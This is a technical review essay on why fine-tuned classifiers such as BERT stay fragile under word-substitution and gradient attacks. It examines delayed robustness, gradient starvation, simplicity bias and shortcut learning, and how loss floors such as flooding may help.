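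The two losses also differ because the training loss covers only the robust half, which consists of the examples that are easiest to fit, while the test set contains sentences of every type. A model trained on little besides plain phrases will probably be confidently wrong about some awkward sentences.

From these curves they infer that the model overfits the robust examples "before the model starts to learn their robust features". Their abstract has "completely learns" instead of "starts to learn", and this weaker wording fits the evidence much better. If robustness is still improving when the loss is near zero, the model hasn't finished learning the robust features. Showing that it hadn't started would require accuracy under attack to stay flat until the loss was near zero.

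Another of their measurements suggests an early start. In ordinary training on the whole of SST-2, the adversarial loss of the most robust tenth of examples dropped over the first few epochs, much faster than that of the most non-robust or swing examples. These examples were becoming harder to attack while the network was still fitting them. (Part of the contrast is built in, because a low average adversarial loss is what put them in the robust group.)

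### Alternating between the two halves

When a model trains on everything, robust and non-robust examples appear in the same batches, so its curves can't show what each kind contributes. To separate the contributions, Zheng and colleagues took the most robust half and the most non-robust half of SST-2 and trained a single model on them alternately, starting with the non-robust half and switching every two epochs for twelve epochs. Throughout, they tracked the loss on both halves, accuracy on unaltered test sentences, and accuracy under attack.

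Switching to the robust half raised accuracy under attack, even though the model had already trained for two epochs on non-robust examples, but these gains shrank as the loss on the robust half approached zero. The loss curves also showed what Zheng and colleagues call a significant conflict between the halves, which they take to mean that the model learns different features from each. The conflict was milder when they repeated the experiment with flooding.

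The first result solidly supports the idea that the robust half contributes something the other half doesn't. It agrees with the experiments that trained on each half separately, and it shows the effect within the same model.

The conflict is weaker evidence of different features than it looks. The robust phrases that Zheng and colleagues print are nearly all positive, and the non-robust ones are all negative. If the full halves are skewed the same way, even moderately, alternating between them would create a conflict even without different features, because a model does better on a mostly positive half by predicting "positive" more often and then has to unlearn this on the other half.

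To estimate the size of this effect, suppose one half is 70% positive and the other 70% negative. When an ideal classifier moves from the first to the second, its log-odds for "positive" drop by about 1.7 for every phrase. A positive phrase that had a probability of 0.90 on the correct label would end up with 0.62, and its loss would rise from 0.11 to 0.47, even though the features have not changed. Balancing the labels within each half would rule out this explanation.

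### A lag or a block

Some delay between low loss and robustness is inevitable, because an example's worst-case loss under attack can't be lower than its ordinary loss. A loss floor depends on what happens after the ordinary loss becomes low.

Robust features may take longer to learn than the simple pattern, in which case the model still learns them eventually with ordinary training. Alternatively, near-zero loss may stop the model from learning them, in which case more training of the same kind won't help. Either way, the model would be fragile after a short run. A loss floor is necessary only in the second case, or if robust features take impractically long to learn without one.

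The curves from the robust half favour a lag over a complete block, because accuracy under attack kept rising while the training loss was close to zero. The run ended after five epochs with robustness still improving, so we don't know where it would have levelled off. Part of the late rise could also come from the measurement, because TextFooler relies on changes in the model's confidence, which are less informative when the model is very confident.

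Arpit and colleagues noticed something similar in image networks. Cross-entropy keeps pushing training examples away from the decision boundary after the network has learned to classify them correctly. They counted the images that the network would classify differently after a tiny alteration. Among training images, this number first rose and then fell, while among validation images the share rose gradually and then stabilised. Robustness therefore later improved on the training examples but not on new ones, and accuracy under attack depends on the new ones.

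The strongest evidence for a block is the shrinking benefit in the alternating experiment, but the diminishing returns normal in any kind of learning could also explain it. The smaller gains do coincide with lower loss on the robust half, and a fitted example may well produce weaker updates. However, by its third turn, the model had already spent four epochs on the same robust phrases and may have learned most of what it could from them.

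The learning rate is another possible explanation. In their standard setup, Zheng and colleagues raise it during the first tenth of training and then reduce it linearly. If the alternating experiment used the same schedule over all twelve epochs, with the rate ending at zero, it would have averaged 83% of its peak in the first turn on the robust half, 46% in the second and 9% in the third. The last turn would then have changed the model much less than the first, regardless of the loss.

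A fairly cheap control could separate these explanations. Train on the robust half until the loss is near zero, then make two copies of the model. Continue both for the same number of updates, well beyond five epochs, at the same constant learning rate. One copy keeps the ordinary loss, while a loss floor holds the other at around 0.2. The outcomes should differ as follows:

| Explanation | Accuracy under attack with ordinary loss | Accuracy under attack with a loss floor |
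|---|---|---|
| Lag | Keeps rising | Rises too, perhaps faster |
| Block | Stays flat | Rises |
| Nothing left to learn | Stays flat | Stays flat |

The constant learning rate removes the effect of learning-rate decay from the comparison. If the decay held back the gains, robustness will start rising again even with the ordinary loss. A loss floor also keeps the parameters moving, which could affect robustness for reasons unrelated to robust features. To control for this, a third copy should have a floor on the same number of non-robust examples.

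Zheng and colleagues trained on the robust half with and without flooding, and flooding improved robustness. But both runs lasted five epochs, so the comparison doesn't show whether early memorisation prevents the model from learning robust features or only causes a delay that flooding shortens.

### Robustness that arrives late

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on what happens if ordinary training continues. A network "groks" when it fits its training data and only much later, with no change to the training, begins to do well on test data. Humayun and colleagues looked for the same delay in robustness. During training they repeatedly attacked the test data with projected gradient descent (PGD), the same kind of stepwise attack that Zheng and colleagues used on word embeddings.

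They found the delay in several kinds of network and called it delayed robustness. A network trained on CIFAR-10 started to resist the attack after about 10,000 updates and was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images after about 200,000. On a training set of 1,000 MNIST digits, a smaller network also needed about 10,000 updates, or 2,000 passes over the data. A 12-layer GPT trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text became more robust to perturbed embeddings late in training. None of these networks had a loss floor or adversarial training.

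Humayun and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. These networks divide the space of inputs into many regions and apply a simple linear rule within each, so small changes to an input can have complicated effects where many regions meet. While the network is fitting its training data, regions accumulate around the data points. Much later, they move away and gather near the boundary between classes, leaving the data points in large, smooth regions where small perturbations have less effect. The researchers say they don't know why this happens so late.

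Their experiments with random labels involve memorising in Arpit and colleagues' sense. On MNIST, more training digits with correct labels made robustness develop sooner, while more digits with random labels delayed it. This suggests that fitting noise delays robustness, but gives no sign that fitting easy examples early does.

The comparison with fine-tuned BERT is only suggestive. Half of SST-2 is about 34,000 phrases, so five epochs in batches of 32 come to roughly 5,000 updates, fewer than these networks needed before their robustness started to improve. But BERT is pretrained, so it could improve much faster or behave differently altogether. Delayed robustness also appeared much later or not at all in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activations using the current batch. BERT doesn't use batch normalisation, but the image networks of Arpit and colleagues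 did, which may explain why their validation images never became more robust. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which can be very small in very confident networks, so some of the late robustness may only reflect a weaker attack.

More recent work has mostly built on the idea of a lag. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes delayed robustness as a third phase after memorisation and generalisation, and illustrates it with another network trained on MNIST. *GrokAlign* (2025) tries to explain this delay through the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output responds to each input. It argues that once a network has fully optimised its loss, its Jacobian at each training point lines up with that point, and it proves that this alignment is the most robust arrangement within a restricted class. It also offers a way to encourage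 the alignment directly, so that networks become robust sooner. If the argument is right, lowering the loss moves a network towards robustness, though perhaps very slowly.

*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) describes something like a block in adversarial training. In its theoretical model, each class has two features, and once a network training on attacked examples has learned one, learning the other may not reduce its error. But in ordinary training, learning the second feature always reduces the error, because some examples can't be classified without it. Something similar may be true of a text classifier. Even if "good" is enough to classify "a good time", other phrases praise a film without that word, so the network has to learn something more to classify them.

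Measuring a lag properly would require following individual examples and comparing when the ordinary loss and the adversarial loss on each one reach their minimum. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) comes close. It sorted training images into ten groups by ordinary loss, compared the groups' adversarial losses, and found that 90% of the examples with high-confidence predictions were the same with and without the attack. But its networks were in adversarial training, which teaches both kinds of prediction at once. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* also used adversarial training. It found that randomly labelling the 5,000 easiest images steadily reduced robust accuracy, while randomly labelling the 5,000 hardest made little difference.

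No one seems to have published such a comparison for ordinary fine-tuning, although Zheng and colleagues must have had most of the numbers, since they calculated both losses for every SST-2 example to draw their maps. Until someone does, a loss floor is best thought of as a possible shortcut. The natural alternative is ordinary fine-tuning run for much longer at a constant learning rate, and a fair test would give both methods the same number of updates.

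## Why a fitted example might stop teaching the network

Training changes a network only through the gradient of the loss, and the gradient from a well-fitted example is tiny. This is the main reason to suspect that fitting "a good time" early could block the learning of that example's robust features, rather than just delay it.

### The shrinking gradient

With two classes, the margin *m* is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other one. The probability of the correct label is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to any parameter θ is

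$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \theta} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor 1 − p is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. It falls from 0.181 at a loss of 0.2 to 0.001 at a loss of 0.001, so the example's effect on the network becomes about 180 times weaker. The same factor multiplies the gradient for every parameter, whether the parameter contributes to a fragile feature or a robust one.

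Fitted examples also lose influence relative to the rest of their batch. Suppose 31 of 32 examples have a loss of 0.001, and the network gives the correct label of the last one a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.693. If their features are of similar size, the one unfitted example contributes about 94% of the summed gradient magnitudes.

This relative decline probably matters more than the absolute one. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT with a version of Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If every gradient became 180 times smaller, Adam's steps would soon be about as long as before. But Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so the easy examples would still contribute only a small share of it.

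### An example with two features

Suppose a linear classifier scores phrases with two features. The fragile feature is a count of favourable words, and the robust feature is approval in any wording. A phrase of praise has a fragile value of 3 and a robust value of 1. The remaining training phrases have the values −3 and −1 and the negative label. An attacker can flip the fragile feature from 3 to −3 but can't change the robust one.

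Both weights start at zero. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the value of its feature, so every update adds a multiple of (3, 1) to the weights. The fragile weight is therefore always three times the robust one. The margin is three times the fragile weight plus the robust weight.

| Training stops at | Weights (fragile, robust) | Margin | Margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 0.0009 | (2.1, 0.7) | 7 | −5.6 |
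| Loss 0.2 | (0.45, 0.15) | 1.5 | −1.2 |

Under attack, a classifier stopped at a loss of 0.2 gives the correct label a probability of 0.23 instead of 0.004, so it is less confident but still wrong. The floor changes the size of the weights but not their direction, and only the direction determines which inputs a linear classifier gets right. Longer training would not help either, because the robust feature's weight grows in step with the other feature's and remains outweighed.

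Other examples can change the direction. Suppose one phrase in ten is an exception such as "wickedly funny and brutally honest", which is praise in unfavourable-looking words. Its features are −3 and 1, the same as those of an ordinary phrase of praise after the attack. A classifier trained on the average loss in small steps relies on the fragile feature at first. When the average loss reaches 0.2, the weights are about (0.57, 0.77), and the classifier still gets the exceptions wrong, with a margin of −0.9. It gets them right only when the average loss has dropped to about 0.12. With further training, the weights turn towards the robust feature alone. A floor of 0.2 on the average loss would therefore stop this classifier just before it became robust.

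A floor on each phrase separately would do much better. If every phrase settles at a margin of 1.5, the weights must satisfy two equations, one for the ordinary phrases and one for the exceptions:

$$3w_{\text{fragile}} + w_{\text{robust}} = 1.5, \qquad -3w_{\text{fragile}} + w_{\text{robust}} = 1.5$$

The only solution is (0, 1.5), which does not use the fragile feature. Ruling out that feature also requires the exceptions, because the ordinary phrases alone give only one equation. So a loss floor can help or harm the same classifier, depending on whether it applies to the average loss or to each example's loss.

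In a network with hidden layers, the features change during training, and learning one feature can affect how fast the network learns another. Most of the theory is about this interaction.

### How one feature crowds out another

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it describes how the most frequent features in a class shrink the gradient for rarer ones, so the network learns the rarer ones more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) turned this into a theory of training with cross-entropy.

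One experiment uses points in a plane that belong to two classes. When no straight line separates the classes, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes, so the horizontal coordinate is enough to separate them. The network then uses only that coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the data. Longer training didn't change this, and neither did dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or a switch to Adam. In this small example, at least, the network seems to be prevented from learning to use the vertical coordinate, not just slow to do so.

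Their theory covers two classes and networks so wide that they behave linearly in their parameters, the same limit that Tsilivis and Kempe used. It follows one number α for each training example, which equals 1 − p, the pull described above. With a learning rate η and weight decay of strength λ, these numbers change together:

$$\dot{\alpha} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha\, U S^2 U^{\top}\right)$$

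The matrix S holds the strength of each feature, and U records how much of each feature every example contains. Their product links the examples to one another. When the network fits some examples through a strong feature, the pull of the other examples that share this feature drops too, including examples that could have taught it something else. For two linked features, of which the first is stronger, Pezeshki and colleagues proved that

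$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2} < 0$$

where $z_2^*$ is the network's response to the second feature at the end of training and $s_1$ is the strength of the first. The stronger the first feature, the less the network ends up using the second.

This comes close to supporting the argument for loss floors, but it describes where training ends. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show the gradients diminishing over the iterations. The starved feature is also not necessarily the robust one. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that starvation can even protect the network from overfitting if the strongest feature also predicts the labels of new data.

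*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes how all the neurons in a layer respond to the same remaining error. Neurons that happen to start out better aligned with a useful feature get larger updates, which align them further and reduce the shared error. The gradient for the other neurons weakens until weight decay dominates it, and most of them stay near their starting values. This would explain how delayed learning can become blocked, since a weak gradient still teaches the network something unless weight decay opposes it.

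Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{y}\rVert^2$. The matrices then cancel out of the equation, and each example's pull no longer depends on the others. The penalty also acts as a mild loss floor. With two classes and λ = 0.01, raising an example's margin above about 3.4, where the loss is 0.034, increases the penalty more than it reduces the loss.

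In tests on images, the method raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack from 30.1% to 67.7%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy under attack rose from 14.3% to 24.9%. These are large gains for a method that never trains on attacked images. The attack was probably mild, though, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually keep almost no accuracy under a strong attack.

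Another of their experiments helps explain how such a penalty works. They coloured MNIST digits so that the colour mostly agreed with the label in training and mostly contradicted it in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4%. Both networks had learned the colour, as tests on coloured images without digits confirmed. The ordinary network was so confident in the colour that the digit's shape could not change its answer, whereas in the other network the shape usually won. (The researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test condition, so the 68.4% is optimistic.)

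### The preference for simple features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied which feature a network uses when several would work. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use that feature as well as possible. If the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, the boundary needs four.

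Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and many coordinates of noise. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. After a few updates, the network classifies new data almost perfectly, but its weights on the simple feature have grown while those on the banded feature have hardly moved from their random starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once an example's margin reaches 1, so a fitted example stops contributing to the weight updates. Under cross-entropy, its contribution shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

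Shah and colleagues also built a dataset of images that each join a handwritten zero to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten one to a photograph of a truck. The photographs alone are enough for 95.4% accuracy, but four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits. Shuffling the photographs between images made no difference to the networks' predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A small perturbation of the digit pixels was then enough to make a network misclassify the image, even though the photograph still indicated the correct class.

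The networks used the simple feature even in a dataset where it could classify only 95% of examples correctly and each complex feature could classify all of them. Their test accuracy was about 95%, but their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in some other way, presumably by memorising them.

The most discouraging result for loss floors is that adversarial training did not remove the networks' preference for simple features. It widened the margin somewhat by combining several simple features, but the networks still did not use the complex ones. Adversarial training keeps supplying examples that are difficult for the network, which pushes it to learn something new more directly than a floor on the loss does.

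More recent work suggests the preference is less absolute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the paired images, examined the top-ranked components of the trained networks, and found that networks do generally pick up information from the photographs. The networks may therefore have learned the second feature without it affecting their answers, much as happened with the digit shapes in the coloured MNIST experiment.

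*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) argues that the features a network learns depend on the amount of data. In its theory, a network favours the rule that gives the shortest combined description of the rule and the data. For a small dataset that is a simple rule, but the rule's mistakes lengthen the description as the dataset grows, until a more complex rule gives a shorter total. Trained networks switched features at about the dataset sizes the theory predicts, though gradually. A similar switch could explain why accuracy under attack on SST-2 rose so sharply when the training data grew from the most robust 30% to the most robust half, but this is speculation.

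It's also unclear how well these notions of simplicity fit text. A feature that treats "good", "nice" and "fine" alike might be complicated for a network trained from scratch but simple for BERT, which has seen these words in similar contexts millions of times. A simple feature also isn't always bad for robustness. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that adversarial robustness and classification of unfamiliar kinds of images call for different degrees of simplicity bias.

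### Shortcuts and equal margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that simplicity bias describes only the beginning of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to pick up the better feature later. They therefore studied a task in which both features are equally simple.

Each input in their task has 300 numbers. One, the perfect feature, always equals the label. Another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large. The other 298 are noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such inputs classified all of them correctly and brought the loss down to around one billionth. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it did worse than guessing even after 50,000 epochs, although the perfect feature alone would have given it zero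 error on both sets.

The classifier had used the shortcut for the roughly 900 training inputs where it worked and the noise to fit the other hundred. Because the shortcut was ten times the size of the perfect feature, this solution needs smaller weights than one that relies on the perfect feature. Cross-entropy training of a linear classifier leads towards the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Puli and colleagues proved that this solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the exceptions are few, the shortcut is large enough, and there is enough noise to memorise the exceptions. More of the same training therefore can't fix the problem, because it leads towards the same solution.

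They also proved that, with more training examples than input numbers, any linear classifier that gives all the examples the same margin must use the perfect feature alone. The weights (0, 1.5) in the two-feature example are a small case of this. Their proposal, margin control, is a family of losses that pull every example towards the same margin. One of them follows the ordinary loss up to a margin *u* and then mirrors it:

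$$\ell(m) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+e^{-m}) & \text{if } m \le u \\ \ln(1+e^{-(2u-m)}) & \text{if } m > u \end{cases}$$

With *u* = 1.5, no example's loss can fall below 0.2, and a margin of 2 is penalised as much as a margin of 1. The floor applies to each example, whereas the original form of flooding acts on the average loss of a batch.

Puli and colleagues tried four such losses on three datasets with known shortcuts. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the shortcut is the background, which usually matches the type of bird. CivilComments consists of online comments, in which mentions of certain groups of people correlate with toxicity. The table gives percentage accuracy on the group of test examples where the model was least accurate.

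| Training loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Margin control (range of four losses) | 79.4–82.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 67.8–69.9 |

Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the result of ordinary training on CelebA varied a lot between them. But all four losses beat ordinary training on all three datasets, and did so again when the researchers chose the training settings without information about the shortcuts. Puli and colleagues show that an assumption behind the starvation theory fails in their linear task. Spectral decoupling, one of the four losses, still works there, so they attribute its success to the equal margins instead.

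Ordinary training on CelebA did best with a large learning rate and strong weight decay. The best such model had a training loss of about 0.4, both on examples where the shortcut worked and on those where it didn't. This suggests that some familiar training settings already act a little like a loss floor.

This is the strongest theoretical support for loss floors, with two qualifications. First, it favours equal margins across all examples, which a floor on only the easy ones doesn't produce. Second, the experiments varied how often a shortcut agreed with the label but didn't test attacks on individual inputs, so a model that relies less on mentions of a group of people could still be highly vulnerable to an attacker who replaces words with synonyms.

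### Learning at a tiny loss

If small gradients stopped a network from learning, its behaviour should freeze once the loss is close to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that a linear classifier does not freeze. When the classes are separable, the weights after *t* updates are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) is bounded for almost all datasets. The weights keep growing, and their direction keeps turning towards ŵ. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the distance from the final direction only like 1/log t. Between the thousandth and the millionth update, then, the loss falls about a thousandfold while the distance roughly halves.

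A classifier can therefore still change considerably when its training loss is negligible. Soudry and colleagues add that it can improve even while its validation loss rises. Zheng and colleagues' curves for the robust half of SST-2 show the same combination.

The proof also shows that only the examples with the smallest margins matter late in training. When the loss is small, the pull of an example with margin $m$ is close to $e^{-m}$, so an example with a margin of 7 pulls about 20 times as hard as one with a margin of 10. The easiest examples therefore stop teaching the classifier, which is a premise of the argument for loss floors, but the classifier keeps learning from the others.

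This late learning helps in the two-feature example with exceptions, where it leads to the robust feature and a floor on the average loss would interrupt it. In Puli and colleagues' task it leads to the shortcut, so interrupting it does no harm. The theorem also assumes a linear classifier and plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam can lead to a different solution.

Noisy labels are a separate reason to stop at a positive loss. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, for linear classifiers with more parameters than examples, stopping early gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Training indefinitely makes the loss on new data grow without bound, although the classifier may still choose the right class. A loss floor could therefore make a model's confidence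 more accurate without making the model harder to attack.

### Other explanations for the missing features

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, blame memorising exceptions. Their example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal is the core feature, and the background is a shortcut that the classifier learns faster. They compare two versions of the task, and in both the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time.

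In the first version, the images contain only an animal and a background. The classifier starts with the background and soon gets most examples right. The cows on sand then dominate the loss. The classifier can fit them only by using the animal, which is the core feature, so it shifts to that and does well on all new images. In the second version, each image also has random details of its own. The classifier memorises each cow on sand by its details, the training loss goes to zero, and no training signal remains for learning the core feature. Bayat and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, a linear classifier in the second version labels new images by background alone.

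In both versions, the easy examples are the same and the classifier fits them early through the shortcut. This early fitting does no lasting damage as long as the classifier can still learn from the exceptions. The same is true of Puli and colleagues' classifier, which stopped learning from its hundred exceptions only because it could fit them through the noise. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) draws a similar lesson from recent theory, that success on the training set, learning the signal and fitting the noise need not advance together.

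Bayat and colleagues' remedy shifts the emphasis away from easy examples. They estimate how a model that hasn't trained on an example would classify it, then lower the loss on examples that model would get right and raise it on those it would get wrong. On CelebA, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.2% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about three points. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 74.6%.

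On this view, a floor on the average loss might still work, because it could keep the network from completely memorising the exceptions. A floor on the robust examples alone, as Zheng and colleagues propose, would not prevent this.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) traces fragility to the way a network combines features. In the setting it analyses, gradient descent leads each hidden neuron to learn a weighted average of the useful features. The resulting network can be accurate on clean data but easy to attack, even though a robust network exists for the same data. Such a network already uses every useful feature, so learning more from the easy examples would not obviously make it more robust.

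A pretrained language model may also have robust features from the start and lose them during training. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) make this argument about adversarial fine-tuning in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* They reason that sentences altered by an attack differ from the pretraining text, so fitting them moves the model further from what it originally learned. They found that the distance between the original and fine-tuned parameters grew steadily during training, and also grew when they put more weight on robustness.

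The method adds a second task to adversarial training. The new model must use its features for an attacked review to pick out the original model's features for the same review from among those of other reviews with the same label. This forces it to preserve information that it would not need to predict the label alone. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on IMDB film reviews under two word-swapping attacks.

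| Fine-tuning method | Genetic attack | PWWS attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Adversarial | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| Adversarial, with original features preserved | 77.2 | 70.1 |

Preserving the original features added about two points, compared with roughly 30 from adversarial training itself. The gains were about three points with RoBERTa and between one and two on a second task. Forgetting therefore seems to be a real but small part of the problem. The distance between parameters is weak evidence on its own because, as Dong and colleagues say, it only approximates how much the model's behaviour has changed.

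The argument could count against loss floors, because a floor keeps changing the parameters after the model has fitted its data, giving the model more opportunity to forget. But Dong and colleagues think that ordinary fine-tuning causes less forgetting than adversarial fine-tuning. When they preserved RoBERTa's original features without adversarial training, clean accuracy on IMDB rose by only 0.3 points. If ordinary fine-tuning mainly destroyed robust features, accuracy under attack should fall as training goes on, but it rose on the robust half of SST-2.

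## How a loss floor works

Flooding reverses the direction of training whenever the loss drops below a chosen level, so the loss hovers around that level instead of settling near zero. Ishida and colleagues designed it to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. In their experiments, they measured accuracy and loss, but not resistance to attacks.

### The rule and its first results

In each update, flooding replaces the batch's average loss L with

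$$\tilde{L} = |L - b| + b$$

where b is the flood level. When L is above b, the two losses are equal and training proceeds as usual. When L is below b, the flooded loss equals 2b − L, so reducing it means increasing L. With b = 0.2, for example, a batch loss of 0.15 becomes 0.25, and the next update moves the parameters uphill on the original loss. The gradient keeps its size and only changes sign. (Adding b back at the end doesn't affect the gradient. It just makes the two losses agree above the flood level.)

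In code, this takes one extra line, `flood = (loss - b).abs() + b`, between computing the loss and computing its gradient. It adds almost no computation and works with any optimiser.

With the flood level that gave the best validation accuracy, Ishida and colleagues' networks often still had zero training error.

They tested flooding on small artificial tasks with some labels flipped, and on standard image datasets with the original labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on test data. Early stopping here means keeping the network from the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

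| Task | Ordinary | Flooding | Ordinary, early stopping | Flooding, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy boundary, 1% of labels flipped | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| Wavy boundary, 10% flipped | 78.5 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Overlapping clouds of points, 10% flipped | 78.4 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, cropped and mirrored images added | 88.1 | 89.6 | 88.1 | 89.5 |

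Flooding helped most when many labels were wrong. The best flood level rose with the label noise, from 0.05 to 0.25 on the task with the wavy boundary. On images, the gains were at most about 1.6 points, and a few settings showed no gain.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports 61.5% accuracy without flooding and 61.0% with it for networks trained on CIFAR-100 with a penalty on large weights. *iFlood* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a different setup on the same dataset and reports 78.2% without flooding and 78.6% with it. It also reports that flooding raised the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT from 90.4% to 91.1% on QQP but left it at 91.9% on SST-2. These results suggest that flooding is a minor improvement at best for clean accuracy on well-labelled data.

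Ishida and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed model, the flooded loss estimates the true expected loss with lower mean squared error than the plain training loss does, provided that b is no higher than the true loss. Suppose the true loss is 0.3, the training loss is 0.05 and b is 0.2. The flooded loss is then 0.35, which is off by 0.05, while the training loss is off by 0.25. This explains why a near-zero training loss is misleading, but the theorem doesn't cover how flooding changes the model that training produces.

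### Early stopping and clipping

Stopping training when the loss reaches b would also avoid a very low loss. Early stopping accounts for much of flooding's advantage on noisy data. On the task with the wavy boundary and 10% of labels flipped, flooding improved accuracy by 7.3 points, and early stopping alone improved it by 5.4. On CIFAR-10 with the added images, however, early stopping gained nothing and flooding gained about 1.5 points. At least in that case, continuing to train while the loss hovers around b seems to help.

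Another simple floor clips the loss, replacing L with the larger of L and b. When a batch's loss is below b, the clipped loss is constant, so its gradient is zero and the batch causes no update. Batches above b still cause updates, which tend to lower the loss on other batches too. Nothing pushes the loss back up, and training stops once every batch is below b. Clipping is therefore a kind of early stopping, whereas flooding keeps changing the network for as long as training lasts.

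### One step down and one step up

Once the loss is near b, downhill and uphill steps alternate. An uphill step almost, but not exactly, undoes the downhill step before it, because the gradient changes slightly when the network moves.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, worked out the net movement when they proposed flooding as a defence for text classifiers. Let J be the loss, g(θ) its gradient with respect to the parameters, and ε the learning rate. The two steps are

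$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \varepsilon\, g(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 + \varepsilon\, g(\theta_1)$$

Substituting the first into the second gives

$$\theta_2 = \theta_0 - \varepsilon\left[\,g(\theta_0) - g\big(\theta_0 - \varepsilon g(\theta_0)\big)\right]$$

For a small step, the difference in the brackets is about εHg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss surface curves. The gradient of the squared length of g is 2Hg, so

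$$\theta_2 \approx \theta_0 - \varepsilon^2 H g = \theta_0 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla \lVert g(\theta_0) \rVert^2$$

The pair of steps has the same effect as one descent step on the squared length of the gradient, with a learning rate of ε²/2. Flooding should therefore move the network towards places where the loss surface is less steep.

The simplest check uses a loss with one parameter, J = aθ²/2, where a is the curvature. The gradient is aθ, so the downhill step multiplies θ by 1 − εa and the uphill step multiplies it by 1 + εa. Together they multiply it by 1 − ε²a², which subtracts ε²a²θ from θ. The formula is exact for this loss, since the squared gradient is a²θ², its gradient is 2a²θ, and ε²/2 times that is ε²a²θ.

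A two-parameter example shows how the network can reach a flatter place without reducing its loss. Suppose the curvature is 5 in one direction and 1 in the other, with ε = 0.1. Each pair of steps, one downhill and one uphill, shrinks the steep coordinate by 25% and the shallow one by 1%. The loss drifts below b, so flooding occasionally adds an extra uphill step, which increases both coordinates. But the steep coordinate shrinks far more between these extra steps than it grows during them, so eventually nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the shallow direction. At a loss of b = 0.2, the gradient has a length of 1.41 when all the loss comes from the steep direction and 0.63 when it all comes from the shallow one.

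In *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) independently connected flooding with methods that penalise the size of the gradient. They also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with a flood level of 0.05. The loss fell as usual for about ten epochs. Once it was close to the flood level, the gradient began to shrink. Networks with a higher initial learning rate ended with smaller gradients, as the formula predicts, because the strength of the effect depends on ε.

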